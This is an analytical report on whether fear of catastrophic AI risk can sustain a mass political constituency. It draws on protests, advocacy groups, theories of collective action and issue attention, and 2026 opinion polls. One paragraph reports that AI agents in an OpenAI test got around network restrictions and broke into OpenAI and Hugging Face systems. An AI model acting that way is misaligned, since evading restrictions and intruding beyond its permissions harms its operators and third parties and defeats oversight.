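# Can AI Risk Sustain a Mass Political Constituency?

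## What a mass political constituency for AI risk would be

Large majorities of people in the United States, Europe and Australia think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing dangerously fast, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a public appeal by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Far fewer protest about it. On March 21, 2026, the protest group Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The organizer, Michaël Trazzi, feared human extinction and wanted the companies' chief executives to commit to a pause that would take effect if they all agreed to it, according to a local television report, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026). *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer,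 estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Stop the AI Race lists 189 on its event page.

One small march proves little about public support, because most people never protest and a new group with few members will struggle to draw a crowd for any cause. But elected politicians pay attention to people who act, and nobody yet knows whether fear of a catastrophe that has not happened can attract large numbers of voters, members and donors and keep them for years.

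### Why catastrophe is hard to organize around

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on a vast scale, up to human extinction. For example, people might use AI to make biological weapons. Or a company might build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and nobody might be able to stop it from pursuing its own goals.

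The danger is abstract, and even people who march against it know it can sound far-fetched. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes Chris, a 33-year-old at a London demonstration in November 2026, who said that superintelligence could extinguish human life but conceded that the idea seems "very crazy and very science fiction." The danger also lies in the future, so people can always put more pressing concerns first.

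It has no identified victims either, because a future catastrophe threatens everyone but has not yet injured anyone in particular. Organizers usually start with victims. Alex McCoy, a left-wing organizer, told Transformer that movements put the people an issue hurts most at their center because those people fight hardest. Other harms from AI have such people: women humiliated with fake sexual images, graduates who can't find work, and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

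Success would be just as hard to see. If campaigners won a pause and no disaster followed, they could not show that the pause had prevented one, and a skeptic could say that none was ever coming. By contrast, residents who stop a building can see that the lot is still empty.

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This made the danger somewhat more concrete by giving campaigners a real case of AI escaping its operators' control. But the victims were two technology companies, which is very different from a widow speaking publicly about her husband's death.

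### Opinion, salience and strategy

Political scientists separate the side people take on an issue from its salience, which is how much weight they give it against other issues. A voter can favor strict limits on AI and still choose every candidate based on grocery prices. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is salience, because the public already agrees but AI "isn't yet extremely important to them." It thinks the US government would halt a race to superintelligence only if AI risk were the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that among worries about AI, the public ranks existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) below job losses and damage to human relationships, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

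Nearly every issue has an issue public, a minority of citizens who care strongly about it, follow it and act on it. A mass constituency is a large issue public outside the expert community whose members will vote, join organizations, donate or protest over the issue repeatedly for years. It doesn't have to be a majority. In an election that would end 51 to 49, a little over one percent of voters can reverse the result by switching sides. Even if seventy percent of voters agree with a position in a poll, they won't change the result if they vote as they always have.

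Some advocates seek policy through experts, officials and companies instead of a mass constituency. This insider strategy has been the usual one in AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes advocates who take research jobs at AI companies or work in government or at think tanks. An outsider strategy relies on public pressure, such as votes, membership and protest.

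PauseAI is an outsider group. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and its volunteers and national chapters want to stop development of the most advanced AI until its makers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. ControlAI is mainly an insider group. Its mission is to "avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence" (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*), and it says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries.

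Humans First began in early 2026 as an attempt to rally Americans on the left and right against the AI companies. In April, under the Tea Party organizer Amy Kremer, it became a group of "grassroots conservatives," a phrase quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

Two other actors are networks built around super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First, which has money from Anthropic, supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Blavity reported that two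 former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched it. Super PACs fit neither strategy well, because they try to change election results but a few rich donors can fund one without any members.

### Four tests

Many things can pass for public support, so this section judges a mass constituency by four observable signs: votes, dues-paying members, small donations, and whether these last after news coverage fades. There are no agreed thresholds for these signs, so the ones suggested below are rough.

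A constituency changes votes when people choose a different candidate, or turn out when they would have stayed home, because of what the candidates say about catastrophic AI risk. If AI risk changed votes, a measurable share of voters would name it after an election as a reason for their choice, and candidates who campaigned on it would do better than expected for their party and district. Politicians who had ignored the subject would then change position for fear of losing. A victory by a candidate who happens to favor AI regulation is much weaker evidence, since she may have won because of her position on rents or her opponent's scandals. Humans in Control, a cross-party organization that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is seeking roughly this kind of influence on voters. It aims to make AI safeguards "a meaningful issue in the 2028 election."

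Membership is easy to overstate. PauseAI US, the American organization in the PauseAI network, describes its coalition as "all belonging to the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI," which treats a poll result as a count of members. An email list is better evidence than a poll, because each person on it has at least signed up, and some will write to a legislator when asked. ControlAI has a list of more than 200,000, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. But staying on a list takes no effort. An organization would pass the membership test if it had hundreds of thousands of paying members who renewed each year, and local branches across most of the country that met without being prompted by headquarters.

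With donations, what matters is the number of givers. A group would pass if it covered most of its costs with gifts of ten or fifty dollars and could lose its largest donor without closing. Humans First shows how far a new organization can be from this. It started on a loan from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, which it was to pay back out of donations from individuals. By the summer of 2026 it had not done so, and Kremer would not give the size of the loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. (Transformer's own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded the Center for AI Safety.)

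Large sums can come from very few people. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects employees of AI companies to grow rich as those companies go public and to put some of the money into AI politics. That could multiply the field's budget without adding any small donors. The wider field's money also doesn't necessarily reach the groups that recruit the public. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls these groups "very underfunded" compared with other AI safety work, though Gates founded one of them and is not a neutral judge.

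The last test, which takes the longest, is whether support lasts after attention fades. After a frightening event people join, give and march, but most causes then lose many of them. AI risk would pass if, two or three years after a peak of attention, with AI off the front pages, dues and donations were still near their peak and the same people still turned up. Head counts at single events can't settle this. More than 200 people marched in San Francisco in July 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*), and about two dozen came to a rally there on a Thursday morning in September (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), but the weekday may explain as much of the difference as any loss of interest. AI has also been in the news so constantly that nobody has yet been able to see how a movement against it holds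 up in a quiet year.

### Three constituencies that look alike

The tests work only if we know what people are voting and paying dues for, because much of the apparent support for action on catastrophic risk comes from people with other aims.

Some people fear catastrophe from AI. Alastair, 60, who marched in London in November 2026 with PauseAI's British branch, told Yeni Şafak that progress in AI would probably end in a loss of human control and at worst in extinction. He wanted an international halt, so regulating chatbots or moving a data center would not satisfy him.

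A much broader group wants AI regulated, for many different reasons. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favor of keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced the declaration, its president spoke of companies that had already harmed children (Hardin, 2026). A legislature could satisfy many of these signatories with rules on child safety, copyright and layoffs, without changing the race to superintelligence.

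Other people oppose a particular building. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, Renee Spaziani helped organize a protest in July 2026 against a data center CoreWeave planned there. Humans First was the national co-host, but most of the thirty or so protesters knew little about it beyond the name, and Spaziani told Transformer, "My focus is on opposing the data center." If CoreWeave gave up the site, she would have achieved her goal, but the company could still train the same AI systems somewhere else.

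One person can belong to all three groups, and McCoy insists that people who worry about their jobs may believe in the larger danger too. But it is hard to count each group separately. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, in an event organized by PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new campaign for citizens' assemblies on AI. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a march that December, Pull the Plug complains of surveillance, misinformation, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, and does not mention extinction. The turnout in February doesn't show how many of the 300 came because of extinction. Surveys have the same weakness. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that the growing use of AI in daily life concerned them more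 than it excited them, but people could give that answer because they fear extinction or because they dislike automated customer service.

### Two positions on whether it is needed

People who want to reduce catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether they need a mass constituency at all.

One camp argues that an effort confined to elites is fragile. Insiders helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. On this view, a policy that no bloc of voters will defend lasts only as long as the officials who favor it stay in office. McCoy adds that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organize will decide what the law contains.

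The other camp holds that an elite-only effort works better. Leicht, its best-known advocate, told Transformer that the AI safety community's strongest assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already have for regulation. He thinks a clumsy popular movement could ruin both, and that it might take up everyone's complaints about AI but drop existential risk, the one concern the other groups do not share. He would instead have donors fund a wider range of serious policy organizations and help candidates of both parties find language and policies on safety before the 2028 presidential primaries.

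## What political science predicts about voters and distant catastrophes

Both camps make assumptions about how ordinary people will behave, and social scientists have argued over assumptions of this kind since the 1960s. Some of their theories imply that a constituency for preventing catastrophe will stay small or disappear, while others imply that it could form and last.

### Why large groups fail to organize

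The best-known reason for pessimism comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it. Suppose a campaign would make everyone safer from AI. That safety is a public good, meaning nobody can withhold it from people who didn't help. If the campaign wins, someone who thinks only of herself can stay home and be safer anyway. If it loses, her few hours or dollars would almost certainly not have saved it. Staying home is better for her either way, and everyone else can reason as she does, so a group can fail to get something that all its members want. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

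The problem is worse in larger groups. If four companies oppose a regulation, each has a lot at stake and notices when another doesn't contribute. Among 300 million people, nobody notices if one person doesn't contribute. Olson's theory therefore predicts that AI companies will organize against a safety law much more readily than the public will organize for it.

Olson thought large groups could succeed only if their organizers found a way to reward people for joining, according to Econlib, an economics reference site. He called a benefit reserved for members a "selective incentive." Some unions could make membership a condition of the job, and doctors' and farmers' associations offered journals and insurance. AI safety groups have less to offer. PauseAI can give its volunteers company and a sense of purpose, but these rewards work best where people know each other, which is a reason to build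 local chapters before a national mailing list.

Olson's theory is less reliable for people who act from conscience. In laboratory games where players can put money into a common pot that pays out to everyone, most put in something, though they usually give less as the rounds go on. Olson doubted that his theory explained much about philanthropic and religious causes, and a movement against human extinction has something in common with both.

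The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked who would pay for a policy as well as who would gain from it. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he explored the idea in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in 1980. His scheme has four cells, and the examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching handout hosted by Stanford.

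| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group | Telecommunications |
| A few | Nearly everyone | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |
| Nearly everyone | A few | Client | Rivers and harbors projects |
| Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone | Majoritarian | Welfare increases |

Strict safety rules for advanced AI belong in the second row. A handful of companies would bear the cost and know it, while each citizen would gain a slightly lower chance of dying in a disaster. Policies in this row face organized opponents, and the people who benefit are not organized to support them. A long halt to AI development might not fit this row, because it would also hurt people who use AI at work, patients hoping for new drugs and savers who own technology shares. If they noticed, the politics would become majoritarian.

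### How attention fades

Public alarm can overcome these obstacles for a while. The economist Anthony Downs was interested in how long it lasts. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, wrote just after Americans had suddenly taken up pollution as a cause, and described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
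2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened and also confident that the country can soon fix the problem.
3. People then realize what a solution would cost. Smog comes partly from cars, and millions of drivers like their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others are bored. By then a newer issue is usually entering its second stage.
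5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programs that governments created at the peak usually survive.

Downs thought the problems most likely to go through this cycle had three traits. A minority suffers from them much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI fits the first trait only loosely, because a future catastrophe has no particular victims. It fits the second well. It doesn't fit the third at all, because AI companies keep releasing new systems that make news. Downs expected pollution to hold attention longer than most problems, partly because it threatened almost everyone and people could blame a small group of rich villains. Campaigners could make both points about AI.

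*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on the US government, using 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which federal organizations began, ended or replaced one another. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where the paper reported a marked difference, including defense, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. The study counted changes to agencies, not public concern, and agencies can keep reorganizing long after voters have lost interest. Still, the result suggests that a short burst of alarm about AI could lead to government activity that continues even if the protests stop.

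### Why distant risks feel weak

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which says that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. Distance can mean time, space, social difference or unlikelihood. For example, people may think of a trip next year as a rest, but the day before they leave they think about packing and getting a taxi. In the same way, people may endorse preventing an AI catastrophe without ever getting to the practical steps. The theory predicts agreement in polls more firmly than it predicts inaction, because it also says that people rely more on their values when they think about distant choices.

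In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber asked why global warming did not scare people more. She distinguished risks that people know from experience from risks they know from description, such as statistics and expert reports. Experience produces strong feelings, which are much of what moves people to act. Description often produces little feeling, and people can know about extinction only from description. Experience can also mislead people about rare disasters, because most have never been through one and conclude that they are safe.

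### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

These theories concern attention and feeling, but Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined votes in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined election results for US counties with records of federal spending and of damage from storms, floods and other disasters. Their data included more than 15,000 county-level observations from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

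They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted what each county received in the three years before an election. They estimated how each kind of spending changed the vote for the president's party, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each year, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county. The previous vote matters because counties that had supported the president's party also got more relief.

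Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet preparedness was better value, since Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

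Short memories do not seem to explain this, because spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over all three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, even though it should have been easy to credit him. The evidence partly supports the explanation that voters reward only spending that goes directly to individuals. Relief won votes only when it was given that way, and almost all preparedness spending went to collective projects. This is bad news for AI safety, which can't be given to voters individually.

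Hurricane Katrina in 2005 temporarily increased public support for flood protection. In 2006, California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, with 67 percent support in Los Angeles County, where little of the money would go. In New Orleans late that year, 30 percent of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there called flood protection the top concern. The two questions differ, so the true fall was probably smaller, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it.

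The study is strong evidence that quiet preparation earns no votes. It is weaker evidence about preparation that voters hear about, because Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage. After September 11, 2001, for example, the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger could see. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact made local disaster preparation a public, community effort. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it. A national fight over superintelligence would be more visible than a levee grant, so the finding about quiet preparation may not apply to it.

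### Reasons to expect a constituency anyway

The case for optimism starts with issue publics. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many Americans had no real opinion on the policies pollsters asked about, and gave different answers when interviewed again. On any given issue, though, a smaller group, the issue public, held steady views. Jon Krosnick found in 1990 that people who considered an issue personally important were more likely to judge candidates by it. He traced that importance to self-interest, values and loyalty to a group. Of these, values are the most promising way for AI risk to become important to voters. Many opponents of abortion have voted on the issue for decades despite having no material stake in the law.

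Research by the psychologist Paul Slovic explains why some people might care this much about a disaster they have never seen. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described two qualities that shape how people judge hazards. The first, dread, is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unknown risk, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. People wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

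Superintelligence could score very high on both qualities. Slovic's findings are consistent with Weber's, because a description can frighten people if it calls up a vivid enough image. People who feared reactors, for example, could picture Hiroshima. For AI, people can picture *The Terminator*, which may help them imagine the danger but also make them take it less seriously. However, Slovic measured judgments about risk rather than political activity.

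Money and organization may matter more than fear in building a movement. In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that there is nearly always enough discontent to supply a movement, and that movements grow when they obtain money, staff and networks. They distinguished adherents, who want the movement to succeed, from constituents, who give it resources. Some constituents are "conscience constituents," who don't expect to benefit directly. Under this theory, known as resource mobilization, AI safety is hurt less by its lack of identified victims and helped more by its wealthy donors. But the theory also allows for professional organizations with large budgets and very few active members, so AI safety groups could flourish without creating a mass constituency.

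Wilson, too, thought that policies with scattered beneficiaries sometimes win, but they need a policy entrepreneur who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the organized opponents on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety without a mass membership. After he attacked the industry in a 1965 book, General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, the company's president had to apologize before a Senate subcommittee, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966. In a lecture on climate policy, however, Schroeder (2009) argued that for the public to beat special interests, a broad part of it must mobilize and stay mobilized, which usually requires people to feel that inaction threatens them or those they love.

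### What one vote is worth

Olson's argument depends on people counting only their own gains. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan worked out in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) what happens when voters also count other people's. In a simplified form, the expected value of a vote is

*p* × (*B* + *a* × *N* × *B*) − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the vote decides the election, *B* is the benefit to each person if the better candidate wins, *N* is the number of other people who benefit, *a* is the weight the voter gives a stranger relative to herself, and *c* is the cost of voting.

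In an invented example, one candidate would cut each American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If a life is worth $10 million, *B* is $1,000. The probability *p* is 1 in 10 million, and an hour of the voter's time costs $20. If she counts only herself, her vote is worth a hundredth of a cent, so she should stay home. If she also gives each of 340 million other Americans a tenth of the weight she gives herself, the benefit rises to about $34 billion, and a 1-in-10-million chance of securing it is worth about $3,400.

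The same calculation applies to an hour of activism. Suppose a million hours of campaigning would raise by one percentage point the chance of a law that cuts the risk by the same amount. Each hour then has a 1-in-100-million chance of getting the law passed, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to a selfish activist and about $340 to an altruistic one.

Group size, the obstacle in Olson's theory, matters much less here. A bigger electorate makes a vote less likely to be decisive, but a decisive vote also helps more people, and the two effects roughly cancel.

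The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the voter is only 55 percent sure which candidate is safer, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the $3,400 falls to $340. In a state that one party is sure to win, *p* might be 1 in 10 billion, and even if the voter has no doubts, her vote is worth only $3.40 and costs her $20. In *Go Vote!*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2008) complained that the model makes "fairly heroic assumptions" and does not explain why so many Americans should vote. AI campaigners face another difficulty, which is that the calculation works equally well for health care or foreign aid, so it removes one reason for staying home but gives voters no reason to put AI first.

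### Predictions for AI risk

The theories make different predictions that researchers can test. If Downs is right, the share of Americans who name AI as a top problem will jump after a frightening incident and fall most of the way back within a few years, even if the systems grow more dangerous. If issue-public theory is right, the share may also fall, but a core of concerned people will remain. Polls that survey different people each time can't easily detect this core, because the 2 percent who put AI first this year and the 2 percent who do so next year may be different people. Researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly.

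Rich donors are consistent with both Olson's theory and McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilization theory, so their arrival does little to show which is right. The theories differ on what happens after organizations spend the money. McCarthy and Zald's implies that organizers and local offices can turn sympathizers into active members, while Olson's implies that most sympathizers will keep letting others do the work unless they get something for joining.

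Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest that politicians will win few votes by taking precautions against an AI disaster, and more by compensating people after one. Krosnick's findings suggest that a minority of voters will still reward a candidate for those precautions, perhaps enough to decide a close primary.

A new AI law would be weaker evidence of a mass constituency than it might seem, because it could follow a scandal and a skillful policy entrepreneur, as in Nader's case, or come from expert networks working out of public view. Shifts in opinion can also mislead if voters are following their party's leaders or a party has adopted the issue for its own reasons.

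Olson's theory also predicts that the neighbors of a planned data center will organize sooner and more effectively than people who fear extinction from AI, because the neighbors are few, know each other and each have a lot to lose.

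## Opinion polls: how many people worry and how many give it priority

Pollsters ask about AI in three main ways. They describe a danger and ask whether it worries people, list several harms and let people compare them, or ask which problems the government should deal with first. Only the third kind of question comes close to measuring salience, and AI scores far lower on it.

### Agreement with a stated worry

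Most Americans say a danger from AI worries them when a pollster describes it. In a late September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC), about eight in ten adults said the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Earlier that month, 73 percent told Reuters/Ipsos they worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

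People also dislike the idea of superintelligence once someone has explained it. At the end of September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette described it to 1,000 registered voters as AI that outperforms people at almost any task, from science to persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

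Four pollsters asked about the survival of humanity in 2026, and their results differ widely. The Quinnipiac University Poll published its results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The magazine The Argument presented its own in a broadcast, which Jain (2026) summarized in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report the other two polls.

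| Poll for | Date in 2026 | Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico | September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| ABC News and The Washington Post | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
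| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |

(Politico's pollster was a London research firm called Public First, which is not the American political network of the same name.)

These answers are more consistent than they seem. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes 35 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned, and Politico's 63 percent includes 26 percent who saw a moderate risk. Without those people, the figures are 38 percent for Quinnipiac and 37 percent for Politico, close to the 33 percent in the ABC poll. So perhaps a third of Americans think extinction is a serious possibility, and another third will express some concern if a pollster brings it up.

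Even the most emphatic poll answers are hard to take literally. In Politico's poll, 17 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That would be about 45 million American adults, but only 189 people are on the list for the march in San Francisco. Olson's free-rider problem explains some of that gap, since a person can be terrified and still leave the marching to others. Many of the 17 percent also probably picked an answer in a few seconds and didn't think about it again.

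Concern varies between countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025). When Pew asked the question in 25 countries that year, the median was 34 percent, and South Korea's figure was only 16 percent. British adults seem to want strict rules. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87 percent supported making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

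### How wording raises agreement

People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, partly from politeness and partly because agreeing takes less thought than looking for objections. Researchers call this acquiescence. In 1999, Pew asked half of a sample whether the best way to ensure peace was through military strength, and 55 percent agreed. It asked the other half to choose between military strength and diplomacy, and 33 percent chose military strength.

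Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,446 adults about AI in August 2025, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Of these, 77 percent worried that people would use AI to stir up political chaos, 71 percent that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent about the electricity it needs. About two-thirds worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions. Since so many worries got majorities, a majority for another is weak evidence of how much people care about it.

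Support falls when people hear the other side. In 2025 Gallup asked adults whether AI was the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or a new kind of technology that threatens to harm humans and society. Each description got 49 percent, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Even within one survey, how positive people sound about AI can depend on the question. When Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March, 57 percent said AI was moving too fast, but slightly more were optimistic about its future (44 percent) than pessimistic (41 percent).

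Poll questions can also prompt people to give opinions they did not hold before being asked. In 1978, researchers in Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Superintelligence, unlike that act, is a real proposal, but some of the voters who told Bryson Gillette they opposed it had probably never considered it before hearing the definition.

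The choice of options matters most for the policy that campaigners want, a halt. Three polls in September 2026 produced three levels of support for one:

- Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.
- Politico asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or to continue. Forty-eight percent chose a pause, 31 percent chose to continue, and the rest did not know.
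- More than two-thirds of voters agreed with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development until the country has safeguards and ban superintelligence outright, as Common Dreams reported.

Many people who accept a pause when a poll offers no other cautious option would apparently prefer a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the country had to compete with China and many hoped for medical breakthroughs.

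The wish for caution is still real, because most people favor it even when a question mentions a trade-off. Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 86 percent were in favor. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73 percent chose safety. Agreement bias can't explain the Reuters/Ipsos result, since neither answer counts as agreeing.

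Most of these polls come from news organizations or universities, which have no obvious stake in the answers. The Associated Press and NORC paid for their own May survey, according to AP-NORC (2026). Advocates have paid for or published others. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, reports that 86 percent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would reject an off switch if nobody told them its drawbacks. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's earlier survey of 2,000 adults as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). People may answer such polls honestly, but an advocate chooses the questions and can withhold unhelpful results.

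### Catastrophe compared with other harms from AI

People who share every worry about AI may still care about some much more than others. The usual evidence that they care least about extinction is the Seismic Foundation survey cited by the Inquirer. The survey, published in July 2025, covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, according to The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation's press release for the survey, gives as the main finding that people expect AI to make their lives worse "in deeply personal ways," such as by eroding relationships. Even these personal worries did not always lead to action. Among parents, 67 percent felt uneasy about AI romance, but only 15 percent would step in.

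Seismic ran the survey, and its staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. The paper says people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between an extinction scenario and their own lives. Seismic advises campaigners to talk about concrete harms, which gives it some interest in a ranking with extinction at the bottom, so it matters whether other pollsters get the same order.

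In the ABC poll of October 2026, 73 percent of adults saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that many jobs would disappear, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent that economic inequality would grow. The fewest, 33 percent, saw a high risk of extinction. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, the most common fears were job loss (64 percent), dependence on AI for thinking (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent), according to Coinlive.

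But ABC asked how high each risk is, which most people probably took to mean how likely it is. Someone can reasonably think a hacked bank is much more likely than human extinction and still care more about extinction. Small differences in ratings can also move a concern several places down the list. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared sixteen concerns using data from October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out at the top, but people rated most of the others about the same.

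Answers in people's own words avoid some of these problems, because the pollster doesn't suggest any answers. In 2025 the online pollster Civiqs asked Americans why they thought AI was unsafe. The main reasons were that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not controlled or regulated enough (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Campaigners on AI extinction risk could build on the complaint about control, but most people who make it are probably not thinking of superintelligence.

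The same ambiguity affects the strongest recent evidence that people give catastrophic risk priority. In AP-NORC's September survey, keeping AI under human control tied with protecting workers as the most widely shared goal for government policy, ahead of the economy, the environment and competition with China. But human control may mean preventing superintelligence from taking over to some people and having doctors read medical scans to others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, but his biggest concern was self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also said there was nothing he could do to control AI's future.

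Pollsters have also asked whether people fear AI itself or the people who use it. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News also found more concern about human misuse. This may discourage campaigners who worry mainly about systems escaping control, but misuse can be catastrophic too. A voter who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus is afraid of a catastrophic AI risk, even if she never thinks about superintelligence.

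### AI compared with other issues

In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent. About two weeks later, The Argument asked voters for their two top issues, and only 6 percent listed AI. These results are compatible because a voter can consider many issues urgent, including AI, without ranking AI in the top two.

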